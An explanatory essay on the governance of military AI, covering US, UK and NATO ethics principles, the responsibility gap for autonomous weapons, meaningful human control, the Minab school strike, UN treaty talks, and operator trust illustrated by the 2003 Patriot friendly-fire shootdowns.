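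Steerability is new, and seems to suit general-purpose AI models better than mine-hunting vehicles. Developers shape these models through training and instructions, and may want the same model to behave differently in different jobs. A tester could change the objective and see whether the behaviour changes to match, perhaps by ordering the vehicle to do a fast search and then a thorough one. However, it is unclear what counts as "internal" behaviour, and a tester who sees only the vehicle's track could not check it.

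The 2026 definition of controllability replaces the 2020 requirement that people be able to deactivate a system with a broader, less definite requirement for corrective action. Corrective action could mean shutting the system down, giving it a new order or updating its software a month later. A tester could fail a system under the 2020 wording because nobody could deactivate it, but its maker could more easily argue that it meets the 2026 definition.

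The four definitions omit traceability. People who monitor a system will produce some records, but none of the definitions requires auditable data sources or design documents. The principle on bias has also narrowed. The memorandum forbids agencies to "embed ideological bias", whereas the 2020 principle would also cover a target recogniser that mistook farm tools for rifles.

The memorandum's part on accountability states that commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting the obligations set out just before that sentence. Those obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The sentence doesn't mention an attack on the wrong people.

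*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* takes a more favourable view. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, since experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain accountable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, calls the standard "precise". The definitions are clearer than most of the 2020 text, but they set no numbers. "As required" leaves the requirement unspecified, and "a level of performance" could be any level. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and much depends on whether those methods supply the missing numbers.

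Privacy campaigners at EPIC have a different complaint, set out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum rescinded a Biden-era one that came with a framework of prohibited uses, high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum has no such framework. Losing it seems more serious than any change in the definitions, because a tester or lawyer can check fairly easily whether a project falls under a ban.

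### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The 2020 principles appear to remain formally in force, but an AI strategy issued in January by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, gives reason for doubt. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy redefined "responsible AI" to mean using models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. It never mentioned the 2020 principles, and it told the department's AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with the strategy. It also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, presumably including the principles.

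But the strategy did not cancel the principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) similarly reported that the strategy neither affirmed nor rescinded the older policy on human control of weapons. The reporter expected confusion because commanders could interpret that policy differently or ignore it. The June memorandum didn't mention the principles either. It rescinded guidance associated with the Biden memorandum, but the principles predate that memorandum by several years.

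The best evidence that the principles still apply is *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on October 14, 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review describes the department's "Responsible AI" approach as one that implements the principles. The department's web page announcing the principles is now labelled as part of a "historical collection", but this shows only that the page is old.

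In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six "tenets" developed from the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo was "not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that its staff should implement it. The principles have had more force for weapons, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them.

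Some members of Congress want a firmer basis. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that would require AI in such weapons to be consistent with the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The date would stop the department from meeting the requirement by rewriting the principles. The department would also have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

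### Where the qualities conflict

A remote shut-off works only if the order gets through, and an enemy will try to jam it. If a drone is designed to stop whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it is designed to carry on, it will resist jamming, but nobody can stop it if it starts to attack the wrong vehicles. As Danks warned, an enemy may also try to use the shut-off itself.

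Schiff's bill contains one possible compromise. Operators would need clear procedures for disabling every function of a weapon, and designers would have to protect it against tampering. An unmanned weapon that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. It could finish an attack on a chosen tank, for example, but could not look for another. This would prevent some terrible mistakes, but it would also be a real military disadvantage, because an enemy could protect every tank not yet selected by cutting the link.

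Another option is to set limits before the mission, which requires no communications link. The UK Ministry of Defence describes limits on where a system operates, for how long and what it may do. Radio barely works under water, so such limits suit a mine-hunting vehicle, which might surface after two hours or when it reaches the edge of its lane. They also fit the US principle, which doesn't specify who or what must disengage the system. The Defense Innovation Board's original wording was "human or automated" disengagement. However, these limits only contain a mistake, so a weapon that misidentifies a bus inside its permitted area will still attack it.

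Other qualities conflict less obviously. A detailed log helps investigators, but an enemy who captured the vehicle could learn from it where the navy had searched. An AI model that its owner can steer easily may also be easy for an intruder to steer. If commanders know that a system is robust, they may be tempted to use it in conditions where nobody has tested it, which undermines the demand for well-defined uses.

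The American and NATO lists don't rank their qualities, so they can't settle which should prevail when two conflict. The British ministry is more open about this difficulty. It expects teams to balance the principles against each other "almost always", and accepts that they may have to weigh ethical risks against military needs. A senior official in each part of the ministry must ensure that staff identify and manage the resulting risks. This makes someone responsible for noticing a conflict, but doesn't determine how it should be resolved.

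### Can anything fail?

Critics object that such lists are too vague for any system to fail. The word "appropriate" gives them good grounds, because an official who has approved a system can nearly always reply that the level of judgement or understanding was appropriate. US personnel must exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement and have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, NATO wants systems to be "appropriately understandable", and Britain wants the relevant individuals to understand them appropriately.

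Even people working from the same list of principles can disagree about what it means. *What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, a training tool made in collaboration with Dstl, explains reliability as performing as intended "in all circumstances", a standard no machine could meet. The British directive, by contrast, says that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside the context for which it was designed. The tool also presents human-centricity as human oversight, whereas the official text concerns assessing effects on people.

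The ministry has also declined to list which systems comply because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that an idea for a system might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team could find an acceptable way. The principles would therefore rarely rule out a concept altogether, even if a particular project failed to comply.

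Defenders of the principles reply that nobody meant them to work as tests. They are supposed to generate requirements, and a system can certainly fail those. For the mine-hunting vehicle, the requirements might look like this:

- Reliable: it finds at least 95 percent of dummy mines in muddy water less than 30 metres deep.
- Governable: it surfaces within ten minutes of a stop signal, or after two hours without contact.
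- Traceable: it stores the sonar record of every lane it reports clear.
- Responsible: a named officer approves each type of water in which the navy uses it.

The figures are invented, but the British directive requires this kind of work. Staff must set performance targets, and define and demonstrate how a system responds to inputs it was not designed for. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it. A vehicle that found 80 percent of the mines would then fail, even if its makers considered that rate "appropriate".

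This reply is right about what principles can do, but it assumes that someone writes the requirements. In the US, that often doesn't seem to happen. The GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to NPR, four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the 2021 tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten is also a small sample, given that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. But the officials had little reason to make their own projects look worse than they were.

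Part of the problem is a shortage of people who know how to turn a principle into a requirement. Officials told the GAO that better access to such expertise would help. The Pentagon division that manages education on the guidelines could hire ten people from 2023, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Britain makes the work compulsory, which should help. But when the ministry issued its directive in November 2024, it called the document an "aiming point" and admitted many of the supporting tools were still in development.

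## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm?

Suppose an army launches a munition that searches an area for mobile rocket launchers and attacks any it finds, but it hits an ambulance and kills three people. Most official lists of principles require people to remain responsible for AI, so somebody should answer for these deaths. But there are several ways to answer for a death, and a person or a government can be answerable in one way but not in others.

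Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit. Philosophers usually attach it to people who had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. An operator who saw a red cross on the screen and did nothing would deserve blame, whatever a court decided.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack medical transport, so an honest mistake would not normally count. National military law can also punish carelessness, but armies often prefer milder measures. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged nobody with a crime.

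Command responsibility is a form of criminal liability for commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and who failed to prevent or punish them. People often use the term loosely to mean that commanders answer for everything their unit does. The legal doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition can't commit one. If no human subordinate committed a crime, a court could judge only the commander's own decision to launch, including whether the commander took feasible precautions to spare civilians.

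A state can be responsible for harm even if no individual is found guilty. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as acts of the state, which owes reparation if those acts violate the laws of war. But many lawyers think an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. The ambulance crew's families would also struggle to find a court to hear their case, because states are usually immune from lawsuits in each other's courts.

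Organisational accountability covers what an army or company does about a failure outside the courts. It may investigate, publish its findings, compensate the families, discipline staff or change its methods. These steps are often the only response, and the organisation can easily avoid them because it usually investigates itself.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Three years later, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in an article called *Killer Robots*. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

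1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns or chooses for itself may do things that its makers and users could neither foresee nor control.
3. Its makers and users are therefore not responsible for those things.
4. The machine isn't responsible either. It cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, which is the responsibility gap.
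6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

The last two steps are Sparrow's. Matthias thought that society would have to choose between giving up these machines and living with the gap.

Sparrow considered who might be blamed for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. If the designers warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, they passed the risk on to whoever used it. The commander gave the order but did not pick the target, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more freely the weapon chooses. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

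He had in mind machines more independent than most of today's munitions, which do not learn after launch. But engineers train a modern image recogniser on examples instead of writing its rules, so they often cannot tell in advance which images it will misclassify. The premise about foresight is therefore partly true even of fairly simple weapons.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that commanders answer for launching a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. On this view, people can be responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen in detail. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian deserves blame, even without knowing who would step into the road, because the danger was obvious and the driver chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a munition near a clinic, knowing that it sometimes misidentifies vehicles, has chosen to put other people at risk.

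This is less convincing when the risk seemed small and the commander had good reason to trust the evidence. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Most people would admire him for that without thinking he deserved much blame.

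Even where blame is doubtful, armies can secure accountability by requiring officers to accept, along with command, a duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences. This is fair only if officers know the risk they are accepting and can refuse it. An officer who is ordered to use a weapon without being told about its errors can neither know the risk nor refuse it.

The gap also depends on the assumption that a person must have controlled all of the machine's behaviour to be responsible for it. Critics reply that designers, testers and users each control part of it and can share the responsibility. Britain's directive on military AI, with its several named people, follows this approach. But each share may be too small to justify any punishment, and each person may have reasonably relied on the others. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems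 For The Military*, add the problem of emergent behaviour, in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed. If every part works as specified and the combination kills someone, it is hard to say whose share was at fault.

A third reply is that the state answers for a death whether or not any individual is to blame. This is right about compensation, which a government can pay without finding a culprit. But if an honest mistake is lawful, the state does not answer in every case. State responsibility also does less to deter individuals, since taxpayers bear the cost.

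One can also reject Sparrow's premise about just war. Missiles already go astray because of faults that no inspector could have found, and few people conclude that using missiles is wrong. Sparrow could respond that a broken fin does not choose a target. But when software mistakes an ambulance for a launcher, its "choice" is also a malfunction, and it isn't obvious why that should make a weapon unethical if a broken fin does not.

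These replies leave a much smaller gap, consisting of cases where it was reasonable to use the weapon and competent testing would not have revealed the harm. How often such harms occur depends partly on how people divide the work of building, checking and using a weapon.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s but did not agree on what it required. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

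Their **tracking** condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the army has a reason not to attack medical vehicles. A munition tracks that reason if it turns away when the vehicle below is an ambulance, even one with a muddy emblem or an unfamiliar shape.

Their **tracing** condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others could legitimately blame them for those effects. Someone who signed a form but did not know how the weapon behaved near a road does not meet this condition.

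This account separates control from pressing a button. A munition could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it, if it reliably avoided protected vehicles and the commander understood its limits. An operator could also approve every strike without meeting either condition. The account is hard to use as a test because responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, and neither condition determines how many ambulances a munition must recognise. In a large programme, one person may also understand the software and another the battlefield, with nobody understanding enough of both.

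Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control is the wrong aim because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer the model of mission command, in which leaders state their intent, limits and acceptable risk, and let subordinates decide how to proceed. Australian doctrine treats control as narrower than command, and lists responsibility and accountability among the things a commander has.

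Their criticism applies to control as constant steering, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require. The comparison with subordinates also has an important weakness. Commanders can delegate to a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and must answer for disobeying a lawful one. A munition can do neither, so a commander who delegates to it keeps all the responsibility and loses one of the usual safeguards.

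### Three standards of human judgement

Governments have mostly chosen looser wording. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares the standards of Australia and its allies.

The United States requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that people can exercise this judgement by deciding beforehand how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not control it manually. Britain explicitly seeks control, through "context-appropriate human involvement". This might require someone to watch a weapon over a town but not one over the open sea.

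Australia described a "system of control" to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019. In this approach, control builds up through many stages, including design, testing, training, rules of engagement and evaluation after an attack, so no single stage has to provide all of it.

Investigators of the ambulance strike would ask somewhat different questions under each standard. Suppose that nobody could watch or recall the munition after launch. An American investigator would mainly ask whether the commander made an informed decision about the area and the type of target. A British investigator would also ask whether traffic in the area made it inappropriate to leave the munition unsupervised. An Australian investigator would ask whether earlier controls had made up for the lack of control after launch. The Australian approach recognises that many people shape what a weapon does, but it also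 makes it easy for people at each stage to assume that someone at another stage caught the problem.

None of the three sets a minimum. The Cove points out that all of them operate within the same law, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The article criticises Australia's AI policy of March 2026 for setting out principles but no operational standard. It argues that, in practice, Australian commanders follow whatever standard an ally has built into the targeting tool. It describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on an ally's AI recommendation and has to ask a legal officer whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

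### The ambulance and the software update

The invented ambulance case shows how a responsibility gap can appear even when somebody foresaw the danger. The army had used version 4.0 of the munition's software without trouble. Version 4.1 was supposed to find launchers hidden under camouflage nets. An operator could see which target the munition had selected, but had only 15 seconds to cancel the attack.

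| Person | What they knew | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Version 4.1 mistook 20 of 1,000 box-shaped vehicles for launchers, up from 2 | Test results for both versions, and release notes mentioning "slightly more false alarms" |
| Tester | The two-day trial included no ambulances | Test plan, and the list of limitations at the back of the report |
| Approving official | The update was "minor" and had passed its trial | One-page summary and signed approval |
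| Commander | There was a clinic near the search area, and the munition had approval | Map, mission order and notes of the briefing |
| Operator | The screen showed "launcher, 94 percent" | Video, display log and timings |

Suppose that 20 box-shaped vehicles used the road during the search. If the errors were independent, the chance that the munition would mistake at least one for a launcher was 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4 percent, with the old software and 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, with the new software. The organisation as a whole had enough information to foresee the strike, but no one person in it did. The developer could have worked out the error rate but did not know about the clinic, while the commander knew about the clinic but not the error rate.

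The approving official is probably the most to blame. The official had the authority to delay the update and could have asked what had changed and what the trial left out. The developer also deserves some blame for describing a tenfold increase as slight. The tester recorded the limitation honestly, but perhaps should have put it on the first page. The commander should have asked whether the software was new, particularly with a clinic nearby. The operator had little chance of recognising an ambulance from a blurred picture in 15 seconds.

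But the operator would be the easiest to blame, because the video shows what the operator saw and failed to do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned about this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over the system, and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to handle a situation that automation had given them little practice with.

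Better records would help to prevent this, and some could prevent the strike itself. The Cove suggests that an operator who passes on an AI recommendation should state the confidence score, the model's identity and the source of its data, and that the commander should acknowledge each one. A flag would mark any recently changed model. It would require fuller documentation and a review after an attack, but would not stop the attack. In the ambulance case, the commander would at least have learned from the flag that the software was new. The article also suggests requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes, and raises the possibility of a new legal review after an update.

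A war-crimes conviction is unlikely because nobody meant to hit an ambulance. Command responsibility does not apply because no subordinate committed a crime. The state might owe reparation if it neglected a feasible precaution, and checking the new software's known errors before using it near a clinic seems to be one. The army could also discipline the official and change how it approves updates.

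There would have been a true responsibility gap if, for example, the developer had found no increase in errors, the tester had included hundreds of ambulances in the tests, and the munition had failed because of an unusual reflection that nobody had reason to test for. The commander would still have had to explain the launch, but it would have been hard to find anyone who deserved blame.

### When approval isn't control

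Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI now does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The concern therefore applies to software that only advises as well as to autonomous weapons.

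The witnesses probably spoke at a hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives, held that day and announced in its notice *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witness list included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Several represent groups that campaign on the issue, but their point doesn't depend on opposing military AI. It follows from the tracing condition, because someone who lacks the time or information to doubt a recommendation adds little understanding by approving it.

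Israel's Lavender system is the best-known example, although the facts are disputed. In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, described personnel approving its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the published figures were baseless. The Cove argues that, whichever account is right, an army using AI recommendations on that scale needs a clear procedure for approving them. That is true, but the time allowed also matters, because 20 seconds is too short to check a target's identity against independent sources unless somebody has already done the work. People also tend to accept a machine's advice too readily, which makes a rushed approval even less reliable.

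### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

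The United States was responsible for the strike. The Associated Press (2026) found that at least one American missile hit the school, although by early July the administration had not directly accepted blame. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to targets that people assign, so no autonomous weapon chose the school. The important question is how the school came to be on the target list.

In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited reporting that US investigators had preliminarily found outdated intelligence to be a major cause of the Minab school strike. Sources later said the military had believed the site was an Iranian naval base, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site's record in the targeting system had not been updated after the site changed.

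People also seem to have missed several chances to correct the record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the military overlooked a note identifying the school. In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own software carried warnings to recheck the old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the strike is harder to excuse as an honest mistake. Some international judges have treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, though others require intent.

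AI's role in the strike remains unsettled. The military used Maven, a targeting program made by Palantir. Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI, but Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, reported in September that excessive reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but this is weak evidence of what happened.

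The accounts may be compatible. People failed to update the record, the software may have used it to recommend a target, and other people may have trusted the software instead of checking. A Lawfare article argues that the real fault lay in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not in its use of AI. This seems largely right, although that process includes deciding which checks to leave to software. Even if a human made the final decision, that person may not have had meaningful control.

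The Pentagon has offered little public accountability so far. Investigators submitted their findings to the responsible military command in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the November elections. It does not appear to have released them since. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell who knew that the record was old, or whether Maven's logs support what officials told the press.

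### The UN talks

For more than ten years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

A group of government experts adopted its latest report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group had already moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the final text left out wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch was more positive in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), calling the report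 a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the issue. Løvold (2026) cites the resolution as evidence of broad support for international controls in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supportive states, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, during the November conference that was to decide the next steps.

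The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide later whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

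*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

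Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons. A state that unlawfully attacks an ambulance is responsible whether a soldier or a munition picked the target. But existing law does not specify how much a person must understand or control before a machine attacks, so it would be hard to prove that a state broke the law by leaving too much to the software. A treaty could set a minimum level of human understanding and control. The experts may still write such a requirement into their text, but Russia, the United States or any other member can prevent it from becoming binding under the convention.

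## Do operators trust these systems to the right degree?

A rule that a person must approve every attack protects civilians only if that person can tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones. An operator who approves every recommendation adds no protection, while rejecting them all makes the system useless. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the system where it works well, and checks or overrules it where it doesn't.

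Operators can trust a system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that they should accept it. In air defence, automation bias can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft, and algorithm aversion can lead it to let a missile through.

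### A worked example

Suppose that software at an air base recommends shooting down 1,000 approaching objects in the course of a war. It is right about 900 of them, which are enemy drones, and wrong about 100, which are friendly aircraft. The results depend on who is at the controls:

| Operator | Recommendations accepted | Friendly aircraft attacked | Enemy drones let through |
|---|---|---|---|
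| Accepts everything | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 89.5% | 40 | 45 |

An operator's overall acceptance rate reveals little about calibration. The random operator accepts 90 percent of the advice from software that is right 90 percent of the time, so the two rates match, but this operator chooses which advice to accept without regard to whether it is right. The careful operator accepts almost the same share and attacks fewer than half as many friendly aircraft. Assessing calibration therefore requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

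The careful operator spares 60 more friendly aircraft than the operator who accepts every recommendation, but lets 45 more drones through. The base would do better to accept every recommendation if a drone that got through did, on average, more than a third more harm than the loss of a friendly aircraft. How much an operator should rely on a system therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on how often the system is right.

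### Three ways to measure trust

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. Researchers ask operators how much they agree with statements about a system, such as that it is dependable. This is the most direct way to measure an attitude, but *Trust Experience and Behavioural Adaptation to In Vehicle Technology*, a set of studies of civilian drivers, warns that the results may depend on who answers and how researchers ask the questions.

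Surveys of officer cadets are also limited because cadets have rarely used the systems they are asked about, so researchers cannot compare their trust with how well a particular machine has worked for them. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed Australian cadets about autonomous weapons, and Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about military AI. Such surveys can still show what future officers expect and might resist.

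Researchers can also record how often operators accept a recommendation, override it or check it against other information. This behaviour is closer to what matters in combat, but the reasons for it can be unclear. An operator with 15 seconds to decide may accept advice because there is no time to question it. Another may check every result because the rules require it, while thinking the checks are pointless.

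The third method uses physiological signals, such as eye movements, heart rate and sweating. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed AI for dogfights, set out to measure pilots' trust partly in this way. In its trials with a jet trainer, researchers gave the pilot a separate task while the aircraft manoeuvred as if an AI were flying it, and tracked where the pilot looked. A pilot who kept glancing out of the window to check on the AI presumably trusted it less than one who concentrated on the task. Heart rate is harder to interpret, because a tight turn raises it whoever is flying.

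DARPA has publicised the flying much more than the measurements of trust. In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a piloted jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). Kendall was still enthusiastic two years later, when he compared machines with human operators and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). His flight is evidence of one official's confidence, but it doesn't indicate whether pilots who work with such an AI would notice when it was about to make a mistake.

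These methods can disagree because they measure different things. Questionnaires usually measure trust in a system in general, whereas operators accept or reject one recommendation at a time, and a racing heart may reflect fear of the enemy. A pilot could report low trust in a safety system, leave it switched on because it rarely intervenes, and remain calm. When the measures conflict, an armed force should probably care most about whether operators accept more of the right recommendations than the wrong ones, since that determines what they attack. Testers can measure this easily in a simulator, where they know the right answers, but much less easily in a war.

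### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died in the two aircraft.

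The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22 when its descent matched the Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft should have answered an electronic query that identifies friendly forces, but its transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had no direct link to battalion headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired in what they thought was self-defence.

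The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists crew training among many contributory factors. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. FlightGlobal reported that the unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before the accident, which also gave the crew grounds for confidence.

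Commanders trusted the system less after the Tornado's loss. They had units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before anything fired. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the units were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile, detected the F-18 nearby and destroyed it.

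The officer wanted to be cautious, but either did not know or had forgotten what the order would make the system do, so the loss of the F-18 is a poor example of blind trust. Someone can have a realistic view of how often a system makes mistakes and still cause a disaster by misunderstanding which mode it is in.

#### What the inquiries found

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. Other inquiries examined those procedures more closely. According to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

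The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. According to Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, it concluded that the Army should not have given such a deadly weapon to crews with so little training. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre complained of "absolute trust in automation" and asked the laboratory to investigate. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that the crews' training had not covered this.

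The Defense Science Board (2005) explained why trust that suited one situation was dangerous in another. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and the system had performed well against missiles in Iraq. But in 30 days the crews faced only nine ballistic missiles, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew that knew only the error rate of one in 10,000 flights would have trusted those alarms far too much.

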